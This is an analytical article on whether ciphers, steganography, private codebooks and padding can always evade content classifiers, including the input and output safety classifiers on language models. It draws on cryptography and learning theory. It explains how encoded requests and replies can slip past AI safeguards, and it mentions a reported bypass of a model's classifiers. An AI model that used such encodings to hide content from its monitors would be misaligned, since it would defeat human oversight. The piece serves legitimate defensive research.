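# Whether the space of obfuscations against content classifiers is open-ended

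## Content classifiers, encodings and the question in dispute

A content classifier is a program that labels text as allowed or disallowed based on its content. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, social networks use them to catch threats and fraud, and companies that run large language models use them to check users' requests and the models' answers. People who want to get disallowed text past a classifier often disguise it. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) describes how spammers garble words that filters commonly catch or add words typical of legitimate mail. A disguise is only useful if the intended reader can still understand the message. Researchers disagree about whether enough varied training data would let a classifier cope with the disguises attackers will use, or whether attackers can always make new ones that the data does not cover.

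### What a classifier learns, and where it sits

A rule that separates threats from jokes would be hard to write, so developers mostly work from examples. They gather texts, label each one correctly, and adjust a model until its predictions match those labels. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this supervised learning in its guide to attacks on machine learning. The trained model then has to label texts that were not in the training set.

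*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, builds such classifiers. The team begins with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted subjects. A language model writes requests and answers of both kinds, so every example comes with a label. Software then rewrites the examples by translation, paraphrase and other methods, and each copy keeps the label of its original. Finally, the team fine-tunes a language model on the whole collection, which means continuing its training on this one task. The resulting classifier scores each text for harmfulness, and the system blocks any text that scores above a threshold.

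An input classifier checks a request before the language model answers it. An output classifier checks the answer, and in Anthropic's design it computes a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can stop an answer partway through. Users can encounter either kind of block, and according to Anthropic's help pages, the billing of a blocked request depends on whether the block came before or after the model started to respond. An output classifier receives only the answer, and some answers make no sense without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer together with the request. On a social network, the classifier checks what people share with each other, and human reviewers do part of the work.

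### False positives

A guard that blocks everything will catch every disallowed text, as Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, while harmless texts are never blocked if the guard passes everything. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier labels as disallowed. How much a classifier can block depends on how many false positives users will tolerate.

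When violations are rare, even a classifier with a low false positive rate can block far more harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day, of which a hundred break the rules. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will block about 10,000 of them while catching at most a hundred real violations. A program that blocked nothing would be 99.99% accurate. For this reason, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) rejected plain accuracy as a reading of the EU law that makes platforms report on their automated moderation.

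Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in a quarter. But 0.1% of even one hundred billion items is a hundred million. The error rate is higher as a share of removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that about 91% of removals on Facebook were correct, so roughly one in eleven was a mistake.

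Developers of language models face the same trade-off. The first system that Sharma and colleagues tested held up well against paid attackers, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For the next version, the team first capped the false positive rate, then searched for the thresholds that caught the most attacks within that limit. That version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues later reduced the flag rate to 0.05%.

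Other classifiers have a worse trade-off between catching violations and blocking permitted content, at least on test sets, which are not comparable with everyday traffic. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3, an openly available classifier, caught 85% of a curated set of violations and blocked 9% of permitted items. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an unprotected language model left 8 of 100 harmless prompts unanswered, and adding a guard model of 8 billion parameters raised that to 26. With a separate set of six safeguards used together, 56 of the 100 went unanswered.

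A developer therefore can't block every input that looks odd, because people have good reasons to send source code, crossword clues, and text in languages the developer never tested.

### Encodings, keys and receivers

An encoding is a reversible rewriting of a message: it changes the surface and keeps the content for anyone who can undo it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, put this in mathematical form. Let Σ be a set of symbols and Σ* the set of all finite strings of those symbols. An encoding is a map g from Σ* to Σ* with an inverse g⁻¹, so that

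g⁻¹(g(x)) = x for every message x.

Suppose a sender encodes the message "meet at noon" with g, which replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, starting again at a after z. A classifier on the line receives only "phhw dw qrrq". If all its training examples were in plain English, whatever it learned about the words "meet" and "noon" is of no direct use, though the word lengths and the positions of the double letters are unchanged. The receiver gets the same string but knows the rule, so it shifts each letter back three places and reads "meet at noon".

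The cipher here is the method of shifting letters along the alphabet. The key is the number three, the setting that the receiver needs to undo the shift. The 25 shifts that change the text form a family of encodings, a set that one rule generates. Someone who knows the cipher but not the key can try all 25.

The receiver is the person, program or language model that must recover the message. The model is the receiver when a user sends it an encoded request, and the user is the receiver when the model sends an encoded reply. Glukhov and colleagues start from the principle that a disallowed message is still disallowed after encoding, provided that the receiver knows how to decode it. Their example encodes "all animals are equal" with the same three-letter shift. An encoding becomes an obfuscation when someone uses it to make a classifier miss the content. Obfuscation also covers plain distortions,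 such as the spammers' misspellings.

Letter substitution generalises the shift by replacing each letter according to an arbitrary table, so "meet at noon" might become "kuub rb sccs". The whole table is the key, and there are vastly more possible tables than the 25 shifts.

Steganography hides a message inside text that looks ordinary, so that nobody notices the message. "Most evenings Eva tends a tiny nursery of orange nasturtiums" is a sentence about gardening, and the first letters of its words spell "meet at noon".

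An in-context language is a code or vocabulary that the parties define and use within the same conversation. For example, two people might agree that "water the ferns" means "meet" and "when the kettle sings" means "at noon". If one then writes "water the ferns when the kettle sings", the other will understand "meet at noon", but a reader who missed the agreement would take it as a remark about houseplants.

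### Attackers who choose

The usual way to measure a classifier is to count its mistakes on examples not used in training. This count predicts later performance if the examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from the same source and each is drawn without regard to the others. An adaptive attacker, who chooses the next attempt after seeing how the classifier behaves, can violate both conditions. The attacker can submit text unlike anything in the training set and can reuse whatever worked last time.

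Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked out how much damage the second habit does by itself. Take a classifier that is wrong on 2% of ordinary examples. A random source of 10,000 examples produces about 200 mistakes. Now let an attacker submit ordinary examples, picked at random, until one fails. That takes 50 tries on average, because 1/0.02 is 50. The attacker then resubmits the failed example for the remaining 9,950 turns, and the error rate comes to about 99.5%. For an ordinary error rate r and a total of m attempts, the attacker achieves

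(m − 1/r) / m,

and this approaches 1 as m grows, however small r is, so long as it isn't zero. To hold the attacker to 5% over 10,000 attempts, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000.

Goodfellow's attacker makes almost no effort, since the first 50 examples involve no cunning. But the calculation assumes that the classifier stays fixed and always gives the same text the same label, and it counts repeating one input as a success. Someone with many different things to say gains little from repeating a single message. They can reuse the encoding, though, so if one message passes under some g, the obvious next step is to send a different message under the same g.

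How far this applies in practice depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Goodfellow contrasts an intruder who must test disguises in person at a guarded door, risking arrest each time, with someone who uploads fake images from a series of anonymous accounts to find out which ones a detector flags. The uploader can keep trying after a failure. Content classifiers can resemble either case, depending on whether the operator watches for repeated failures and acts on them.

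### The two claims

The coverage claim is the view that enough varied training data lets a classifier handle the encodings attackers will use. In its strongest form, it holds that attackers work from a limited stock of operations, such as swapping symbols, reordering them, translating and renaming. A classifier that is itself a capable language model can learn those operations from some examples and recognise instances and combinations that were never in its training data, so a developer doesn't need to collect every encoding. On this view, any encoding such a classifier still can't decode will tend to be undecodable for the receiver as well, or else will look strange enough to stand out.

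A natural test of whether a classifier generalises is to try it on held-out encodings, which the developer keeps out of training. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test with 5,681 attempts to get past their system, using transformations that were absent from the rewriting step in training. The model with classifiers refused over 95% of held-out attempts, against 14% for the model without them. The share of attacks caught generally rose with the amount of training data and the number of transformations used to vary it. Sharma and colleagues still wrote that new attack strategies would emerge.

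The open-endedness claim is that attackers can always produce usable encodings that past training data does not cover. In its strongest version, the argument is that two parties can invent an encoding whenever they like and tell no one else, while training data, however large, is a finite record of what people had tried or imagined by a certain date. On this view, for any such record, an attacker can construct an encoding outside it that the receiver can easily decode and the classifier cannot distinguish from harmless text.

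Glukhov and colleagues take a similar position. They argue that if a classifier's operator doesn't know which encodings a receiver can undo, the operator can't tell by inspecting a string whether it is harmless or an encoded harmful string. They conclude that controlling a language model's outputs is a computer security problem, to be addressed with tools such as access controls and user monitoring, and that machine learning will not solve it.

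One claim is about which encodings attackers will use and the other is about which they can produce, so the two are not exact opposites. Attackers may well leave many possible encodings untried.

### Why the answer matters

If the coverage claim is right, training a classifier on each new encoding also protects it against related encodings, so the gaps shrink and developers can gradually spend less on collecting attack data. If the open-endedness claim is right, training blocks only the encodings that attackers have already used, and developers have to keep collecting data for as long as anyone keeps inventing new ones.

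Each round of training a classifier against a new attack takes engineers' time and can also burden users. In June 2026, after outside researchers reported a way round Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier against it. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The same announcement calls full robustness "probably impossible". However, the burden on users need not grow with every round. Five weeks later, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) described how Anthropic had retrained a different classifier on more carefully drawn rules, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

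The answer also affects how far a good test result can be trusted. NIST advises judging a defence by how it handles unforeseen attacks as well as known ones, and says that many new defences look strong but soon fail against kinds of attack their designers hadn't considered. A high score on held-out encodings is much more reassuring if the encodings attackers invent later resemble those in the test. NIST cites Glukhov and colleagues' impossibility result but still recommends testing before release, because blocking many known routes of attack can make an attack require more skill or patience than most would-be attackers have.

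## What "open-ended" can mean

People who call the space of encodings open-ended can mean at least four things. Some mean size, that there are too many encodings to list. Others mean novelty, that new kinds keep turning up. A stronger claim is unlearnability, that no sample a developer could feasibly collect would teach a classifier to handle the rest. The fourth is replenishment, that whenever a classifier learns to catch one kind of encoding, attackers can easily make another that works.

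Three ways of disguising "meet at noon" show how much these claims differ. The sender can substitute letters, or pad the message by leaving it intact and surrounding it with innocent text. The sender and receiver can also use a private codebook, in which "water the ferns" means "meet" because they agreed on it somewhere the classifier has no access to.

### Size

In a substitution table, there are 26 choices for the letter that replaces a, 25 for the one that replaces b, and so on, which gives 26! or about 4 × 10²⁶ possible tables. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 13 billion years to get through them all.

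For any one message, though, most of those tables produce duplicate encodings. "Meet at noon" uses six different letters, so only six entries in the table matter, and there are 26 × 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21, or about 166 million, different encoded strings. The length of a message also limits the number of possible strings. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27¹², or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, strings of twelve characters, far fewer than the number of tables.

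Padding has no such limit if texts can be as long as the sender likes. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses this to prove that the set of prompts a policy blocks is infinite. If the set were finite, it would have a longest member. But adding a harmless remark about the weather to the front of that prompt would make a longer one that also belongs in the set, which is a contradiction. Real language models can accept only a limited amount of text at once, so for them the set is finite, though Vassilev adds that Earth doesn't have enough resources to go through it.

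Knowing whether the set of possible obfuscations is finite or infinite isn't enough to predict whether a classifier can detect them. A one-line program can find every text that contains the words "meet at noon", even though there are infinitely many of them. A private codebook may have only two hundred entries, but a classifier that has never seen it has no basis for recognizing messages that use it.

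### The argument from size

Arguments from size are nevertheless common. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, puts the number of possible prompts to a model like GPT-5 at one followed by a million zeros, and points out that testing them all would take longer than the age of the universe. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the proof in June 2026 by contrasting a finite set of rules with "effectively limitless" ways to hide harmful intent. Applied to training, the argument goes like this:

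1. The family contains more encodings than anyone could list.
2. A training set contains only as many examples as someone can collect, so nearly all of the family is missing from it.
3. Therefore, training can't teach a classifier to handle the family.

The first two steps are true of letter substitutions. The third doesn't follow from them unless we also assume that a classifier can handle only the encodings included in its training data.

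If that premise were true in general, no classifier could work on plain English either. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words. Even if only one in 10⁴⁰ is sensible, that leaves 10⁴⁰ sentences, and no spam filter has trained on more than a tiny fraction of them. Spam filters still work because words and phrases recur.

Letter substitutions have regularities too. Every table turns "meet at noon" into a string with the pattern 1223 43 5665, where each digit stands for a different letter. A classifier that uses patterns of repetition instead of letters therefore has to recognise only one pattern instead of 166 million possible strings. Different messages can share a pattern ("need ID, Otto" has the same one), but longer texts leave fewer possible readings. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) found that about 1,500 training tables were enough for a neural network to solve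 puzzles made with tables it had never seen.

People can make the same mistake when arguing about testing. The number of tests a developer needs depends on how often the system fails, not on the number of possible prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts are enough to keep the risk of wrongly passing a system below 5% if its true failure rate is 1%, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The result is the same whether the tester draws those prompts from a pool of a million or from Schulhoff's far larger one.

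Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Kaur calculates that for a failure rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure can't halve the odds of that rate relative to one half as high. The trials also have to be roughly independent. Schulhoff objects that testers usually run guardrails against fixed sets of prompts written to attack other systems, which makes the guardrails look stronger than they are. This is a better objection here than the one about the million zeros.

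A classifier can learn some families of obfuscation only by learning most of their members one by one. Suppose a private codebook contains 1,000 innocent phrases, and a coin toss decided whether each one stands for something disallowed. A classifier that has learned 100 of the phrases can only guess at the other 900, so its overall error rate will be about 45%. To get down to 5%, it would have to learn 900 of them. The codebook is tiny compared with the family of letter substitutions, but a classifier can't learn it from any sample that leaves out much of it.

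This changes if the parties define their code inside the conversation and the classifier reads the whole exchange. The classifier can then decode "water the ferns" without having seen it in training, provided it can apply a definition, which is a general skill that other examples might teach. So whether an encoding is learnable depends partly on what text the classifier is given.

### Novelty

The claim that new kinds keep appearing is one that a developer can try to measure. Good (1953), in *The population frequencies of species*, published a way to estimate the chance that the next observation belongs to a kind nobody has recorded yet, and gave Alan Turing much of the credit. If N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once among them, then

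probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N.

Suppose a platform has logged 1,000 attacks, and 40 kinds of encoding appear in the log exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is 40/1,000, so about 4% of the next attacks should use a kind of encoding that isn't in the log yet.

We can see why this works by removing one attack from the log and checking whether its kind appears among the other 999. If it doesn't, that attack would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. If we do this for each attack in turn, exactly 40 of the 1,000 turn out to be new in this sense.

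The reasoning assumes that the next attack comes from the same unchanging distribution as those in the log. If the draws are also independent, the estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017). *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that even then, no method can estimate the unseen probability to within a set percentage of its true value for every possible distribution. Good-Turing does well when there are many rare kinds, as with power laws, but can fail when the probabilities of rarer kinds drop quickly.

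The 4% is also the chance that the next attack is of an unseen kind, not the number of unseen kinds. A single unseen kind could account for all of it, or ten thousand could share it. If the distribution stays fixed, this chance falls towards zero as the log grows, even if there are infinitely many kinds. For example, if the log grew to 10,000 attacks and contained 100 kinds seen exactly once, the estimate would fall to 1%. New kinds could then keep appearing forever while making up a shrinking share of attacks, so their appearance alone doesn't contradict the coverage claim.

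Adaptive attackers break this assumption. Someone who knows which encodings the platform catches will pick one it hasn't seen, so that person's next attack is new with probability 1, whatever the value of N₁/N. If only 10% of attacks come from people who do this, and the rest go on as before, the share of new kinds rises from 4% to

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 13.6%.

In an extreme case, all 1,000 logged attacks use the same encoding. N₁ is then zero, and so is the estimate. But once the platform blocks that encoding, attackers who want to continue have to switch to something else. The log also contains only attacks that somebody noticed, so a kind that always gets through never appears in it.

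Software testers face a version of this problem. A fuzzer is a program that looks for bugs by feeding another program huge numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats the behaviours that these inputs trigger as species, and uses Good-Turing to put an upper bound on the chance that an error remains undiscovered when none has been found. But many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and vary them, so their chance of hitting a particular bug rises as they run. Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk for these fuzzers, and that an engineer might need to run the test orders of magnitude longer than the estimates indicate. They call this adaptive bias and propose estimators that deal with it. They could study how a fuzzer adapts, but a platform doesn't know how its attackers choose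 their next attempt.

### What the attacker may submit

Good-Turing fails when the attacker can respond to the defender's model. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observe that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model defines a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If the procedure depends on the model, there is no fixed distribution to sample.

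Gilmer and colleagues also sort attackers by what they are free to submit. The most restricted attacker must change a given input so slightly that a person can't tell the difference. Others can change the input as much as they like, as long as they preserve its content. Some have no starting input and can submit anything that carries the required content, while others can submit anything that looks genuine to a person. The least restricted can submit anything.

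Letter substitution is clearly not a small change, since "phhw dw qrrq" differs from "meet at noon" in every letter. If the attacker could replace at most two of the ten letters, there would be only 28,375 altered versions, which would be easy to list. Encodings belong with the attacks that must preserve the content of a given text, a constraint that applies to a sender who has to deliver one particular message. A sender who can choose the wording, like most spammers, only has to get some suitable content across.

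Whether an obfuscation preserves the content depends on how that is judged. For a photograph, a human viewer judges whether the content is still there. For malware, the test is whether the program still works. An encoded message is closer to malware. Its content is intact if the receiver can recover it with the key, even if it looks like nonsense to everyone else. Steganography also requires the text to look genuine to anyone who reads it.

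An attacker with no restrictions could send random letters, and a content classifier would probably let them through. This is harmless because the letters are useless to any receiver. It is different for someone trying to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face, one of the paper's examples, because that attacker only wants the system to make a mistake.

Receivers often tolerate a lot of distortion. Gilmer and colleagues describe pirates who stream pay-per-view boxing matches and crop the picture to get past copyright detectors. Viewers can see the cropping and don't mind. They found no convincing real case in which an attacker needed changes that nobody could detect, although much of the defence research at the time dealt with tiny changes. A guarantee against small changes therefore gives little protection against encodings.

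### What counts as a new kind

Shifting each letter of "meet at noon" forward by three and then reversing the whole string gives "qrrq wd whhp". Suppose a classifier's training data included shifts and reversals but never the two together. This encoding is new if each combination of steps counts as its own kind, but not if only the individual steps count.

With ten known steps and sequences of up to five, there are 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 sequences. Analysts could count these as 111,110 kinds, as ten, or as one, "combinations of the ten steps". Some sequences don't produce a new encoding. A shift of three followed by a shift of five is a shift of eight, two reversals cancel out, and any two substitution tables applied in a row are equivalent to a single table.

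Whether an encoding counts as new depends on how it is described. Every encoding that a computer can carry out is a sequence of instructions from its processor's fixed list, so at that level no encoding ever contains a new step. Giving each encoding its own name makes every one of them new. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither helps a developer decide what to train on.

The Good-Turing estimate also depends on this choice. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 logged attacks are letter substitutions, each with a different substitution table, and the other 100 are simple reversals. An analyst who sorts them by method finds two kinds, neither of which occurs only once, and estimates a 0% chance that the next attack will be of a new kind. If the analyst sorts them by substitution table instead, 900 kinds occur only once, and the estimate is 90%.

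Sorting encodings by their effect on the classifier is more useful. Two encodings are of the same kind if training on one enables the classifier to catch the other. By this standard, each substitution table is a separate kind for a filter that memorises strings, while all 4 × 10²⁶ are one kind for a filter that has learned to solve them. Whether a shift followed by a reversal is a new kind can be tested by training the classifier on each step separately and then running it on the two combined. The strong form of the coverage claim predicts that a capable model will pass this test. A model that passes with two steps might still fail with six.

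Under this definition, a new kind of obfuscation is one that past training doesn't cover. "Attackers keep finding new kinds" then only means that the classifier keeps failing to generalise, so it is no longer a separate reason to expect failure.

### Replenishment

Replenishment is the closest of the four senses to the open-endedness claim, but it adds that attackers can produce the new encodings with little effort. It can hold even if every family is learnable. An attacker might use letter substitution until the classifier catches it, then switch to reordering words, then to something else. Each family may be easy to learn from a modest sample, but the developer gets that sample only after the attacker has started using the family, so the attacker always has a period of success. Malware authors who re-encrypt their code for each copy rely on a similar head start.

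A large family of obfuscations is also not enough for replenishment. Once a classifier has learned to solve letter substitutions in general, an attacker gains nothing by switching to another of the 4 × 10²⁶ substitution tables.

Cost matters because an encoding can exist but be too expensive to find. Vassilev argues that some prompt will evade any fixed set of checks, but notes that the proof doesn't show how to construct one. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev's goal is for defenders to keep searching for and fixing weaknesses until finding a new one costs more than attackers can afford.

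Schulhoff doubts that the extra effort deters people. In live contests against guardrails, participants sometimes took longer to get through but did not give up. This is some evidence for that view, but contestants enter in order to beat the guardrail, whereas a scammer who finds one platform too slow can try another.

Suppose finding an encoding that gets past a classifier costs $200, and each message delivered with it earns $5. The attacker profits if more than 40 messages get through before the operator blocks the encoding. Doubling the search cost raises the break-even point to 80 messages. An operator who blocks the encoding after 30 messages makes the attack unprofitable in both cases, even without having blocked any encodings in advance.

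Padding a message with irrelevant text takes an attacker almost no effort, but it stops working once the classifier learns to find the message inside the padding. A private codebook is also easy to make, and two people can write a new one in minutes that no past training data covers. They still have to share it. Two friends can do that in person, but someone who wants a language model to answer in code has to explain the code to the model, usually in the same conversation that the classifier monitors.

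## When a sample of encodings covers the rest

Letter substitution is a good test of the coverage claim because nobody could train on more than a tiny fraction of the 4 × 10²⁶ possible substitution tables. Shen and Smith's network, ALICE, solved puzzles made with tables it had never seen, and they also measured how many tables the training set had to include and where the method failed. Learning theorists have worked out more general conditions under which a limited sample of encodings is enough.

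### The ALICE experiment

ALICE is an 85-million-parameter transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Shen and Smith trained it on English quotations of 15 to 300 characters. For each example, they encoded a quotation with a substitution table and gave the network the encoded text and the original, but not the table. In testing, the network received only the encoded text.

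To find out how many tables the network needed, they trained it separately on pools of 10, 100, 250, 500, 750, 1,000, 1,500, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 tables. The total number of examples stayed the same, so each table came up more often in a smaller pool. The test tables were drawn at random from all 26! possible tables, so the chance of one also appearing in training was practically zero. The network decoded texts in unseen tables almost perfectly when trained on 1,500 tables, but not when trained on 1,000. Those 1,500 tables are about 3.7 × 10⁻²⁴ of all possible tables.

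Every version did well on the tables in its own pool. The versions that failed on new tables reached that level much faster, which Shen and Smith took as a sign of memorisation. With 750 or 1,000 tables, accuracy on unseen tables was high early in training, then fell quickly and never fully recovered. A developer who had stopped at 1,000 tables could easily have concluded that the family was unlearnable.

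The sample included only 1,500 tables, but training used about 4.8 million encoded texts (50,000 steps of 96 texts each), or 3,200 per table. That many examples are easy to produce because software can encode any text and the correct answer is known in advance. A developer with only a handful of intercepted messages in an unknown code does not have such a supply.

Shen and Smith also found that the network's early layers mostly work out letter frequencies and its later layers assemble words. Substitution changes the symbols but preserves these regularities of English, whatever the table. They also tested a version trained on seven languages without language labels, using a 256-character passage from a 17th-century Latin manuscript re-encoded with random tables. It got 2.8% of the characters wrong on average.

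Part of the success comes from the network's design. Before producing its output, ALICE averages its internal representations of each symbol over all of that symbol's occurrences, so a symbol always decodes to the same letter. Shen and Smith built in this fact about letter substitution, which the network would otherwise have had to learn.

The same feature prevents ALICE from decoding other ciphers, such as the Vigenère cipher, which changes the shift from one letter to the next. If the shifts alternate between one and two, "meet at noon" becomes "ngfv bv oqpp", in which the first p stands for o and the second for n. ALICE has to decode both as the same letter, so no amount of training would let it decode this message correctly.

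The experiment also left spaces and punctuation unencoded, so the input revealed the length of every word, and a one-letter word in English is nearly always "a" or "I". Finally, ALICE only recovers text. A platform would still have to decide which incoming texts to decode and then run a content classifier on the results.

### Why short texts stay ambiguous

On texts under 30 characters, ALICE often made five or more errors. By about 75 characters, over 90% of texts had at most one error, and at around 150 characters about 95% had none.

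One reason is that a short encoded text can have several sensible readings. *Revisiting Unicity Distance* (Lin, 2024) gives the example of "XYZ", which could stand for "cat" or "dog". In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon worked out how much text it takes to leave only one sensible reading, a length called the unicity distance.

The calculation compares the uncertainty in the key with the predictability of the language. A random substitution table contains log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits, of uncertainty. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of English carries only about 1.5, because so much of the language is predictable (u usually follows q, for instance). The difference of 3.2 bits per letter is the redundancy of English. Dividing one by the other gives

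unicity distance ≈ 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters.

Each additional letter of encoded text cuts the number of wrong keys that still produce sensible English by a factor of 2^3.2, or about nine. After 20 letters, about 22 million wrong keys should remain. After 28 letters, the expected number is less than one.

This is only a rough guide to when the message becomes readable, since many of those wrong keys differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain. "Attack at dawn" uses seven different letters, and Lin calculates that only about 32 of the 88 bits affect its encoding, so a reader can recover the message without learning the rest of the table.

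Lin tested the estimate on passages from six novels and found that 18 letters were enough to identify more than 99% of them. But the only candidates were other passages from the same novels, a much smaller set than all of English. In Shannon's experience, several solutions were usually easy to find for 20 letters of encoded text, while 30 letters nearly always had only one.

Ambiguity also doesn't explain every error ALICE makes on short texts. Given an encoded version of "simplicity saves strength", which has 23 letters, it returned "simplicity soues strength". Since "soues" isn't a word, the network had failed to use available information rather than found another valid reading.

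More training can't resolve the ambiguity when an encoded string could stand for either an allowed message or a banned one. Suppose a platform allows "meet at noon" but bans "need ID, Otto", which has the same pattern of repeated letters. Any string that one substitution table produces from the first message can be produced from the second by another table. A classifier that sees only the string must give it the same label in both cases. If the two messages are equally common and the sender picks tables at random, the classifier will be wrong half the time. To do better, it would need other information, such as the rest of the conversation.

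The unicity distance depends on the size of the key. A shift cipher has only 25 keys, or 4.6 bits, so a few letters can be enough to determine the message. Shannon worked through one example that took five letters. The formula gives fewer than two because it uses the redundancy of long texts, and the first few letters of a text are harder to predict. If the sender instead picks a new random shift for every letter, the receiver needs a key as long as the message. Each letter then adds 4.7 bits of key but only 3.2 bits of redundancy, so no length of text is enough to determine the message.

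### Encodings the developer knows

*Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (Montasser, Shao and Abbe, 2024) presents a theory of learning from a known set of encodings. ("OOD" stands for "out-of-distribution", meaning inputs unlike the training data.) The developer has a sample of ordinary labelled texts, a class H of classifiers to choose from, and a set T of transformations, which here are encodings. As before, an encoding doesn't change a text's correct label.

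For a classifier h and an encoding g, the error is the probability that h gives the wrong label to the encoded version of a random text x with correct label y:

err(h, g) = Pr[h(g(x)) ≠ y].

The worst-case error of h is the largest value of err(h, g) over all g in T. The developer picks the classifier whose worst-case error on the training sample is smallest. Montasser and colleagues prove that

m = O((vc(H∘T) + log(1/δ)) / ε²)

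examples are enough. With that many, the chosen classifier has a worst-case error within ε of the best that any classifier in H can achieve, with probability at least 1 − δ. The O means "up to a constant factor". Halving ε quadruples the number of examples.

The term vc(H∘T) is a VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. A class "shatters" a group of texts if, for every way of labelling them allowed or disallowed, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group the class can shatter.

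For example, the classifiers that flag every text longer than some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1. They can shatter one text but no pair, because no cut-off flags the shorter text and passes the longer one. The class of all blocklists made from 10,000 words has a VC dimension of 10,000, because for every labelling of the 10,000 one-word texts there is a blocklist that fits it.

The class H∘T consists of every rule that applies an encoding g from T to a text and then labels the result with a classifier h from H. The number of examples therefore depends on how flexible the classifiers and encodings are together.

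If T is finite, this flexibility grows very slowly with the number of encodings. To shatter m texts, a class must be able to label them in all 2ᵐ ways. A class with VC dimension d can label m texts in at most (em/d)ᵈ ways, where e is about 2.718, so adding the encodings multiplies this by at most |T|, the number of encodings. It follows that

vc(H∘T) ≤ O(vc(H) + log |T|).

Multiplying the number of encodings by a thousand adds only about ten to the sum in brackets, using logarithms to base 2. Including all 26! substitution tables adds about 88, the same 88 bits that determine the unicity distance. The bound depends on the number of encodings only through its logarithm, which makes the objection to arguing from size precise.

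The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically because the developer knows the encodings and can turn one labelled text into an example of each. Montasser and colleagues contrast this with a developer who has to collect separate data for each of k unrelated sources and so needs a number of examples proportional to k.

The bound covers the number of examples but not computing time. Checking all 26! tables one at a time to find a classifier's worst encoding is infeasible. Developers usually add encoded copies of their examples to the training data instead, as Anthropic did for its constitutional classifiers. Montasser and colleagues prove that adding a copy in every encoding works if some classifier in H handles all of T without error. If none does, this training reduces the average error, which can be low even when the classifier handles one encoding badly.

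Even an infinite set of encodings can add nothing to the VC dimension. Suppose a list of numbers represents each text, and every classifier in H multiplies that list by a matrix W and then applies some function f to the result. Neural networks have this form. If an encoding is linear, it is also multiplication by a matrix, which we can call G. Then

h(g(x)) = f(WGx),

and WG is just another matrix. As long as H allows every possible W, the encoding followed by the classifier is equivalent to a classifier that H already contains. H∘T therefore lies inside H and can't have a larger VC dimension.

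Letter substitution fits this description. If we represent each letter by 26 numbers, with a 1 in that letter's place and 0 everywhere else, a substitution table rearranges the numbers. Reordering the letters of a fixed-length text is linear too, and so is any combination of the two.

However, this result doesn't guarantee that H contains a classifier that does well on every encoding. For "meet at noon" and "need ID, Otto", the best achievable worst-case error is at least 50%, and the theorem only ensures that the developer gets close to that.

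The attacker in this model also has to commit to an encoding before seeing the message. If each of 100 encodings gets a different 1% of messages past the classifier, the worst-case error is only 1%, but an attacker who chooses the encoding for each message will always get through.

### A simple class that becomes hard to learn

Encodings can also make a very simple class hard to learn. For any number k, Montasser and colleagues construct a case in which vc(H) = 1 but vc(H∘T) is at least k.

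For k = 1,000, there are 3,000 phrases and one encoding for each choice of 1,000 of them. Each encoding rewrites all 3,000 phrases as new strings that no other encoding uses. It also has its own classifier, which flags its 1,000 chosen phrases in encoded form and passes everything else. At most one classifier flags any given string, so the class can't shatter even two strings. But if the phrases are encoded first, the same classifiers can label 1,000 of the original phrases in any way, because some encoding's chosen phrases include all of those 1,000 that should be flagged and none of the rest of the 1,000.

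Now suppose people use only 2,000 of the phrases, all harmless, and the developer doesn't know which. The correct classifier flags the 1,000 unused phrases. After 1,000 examples, at least 2,000 phrases haven't come up, and at least half of these are in use. Any classifier in H flags 1,000 phrases, so on average the developer's choice will wrongly flag at least 500 of the 2,000 in use, an error of at least 25% under the correct classifier's encoding.

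The developer could avoid all these mistakes by passing everything, but that rule isn't in H. The theorem covers only "proper" learners, which must choose a classifier from H, and Montasser and colleagues leave open whether other learners need fewer examples.

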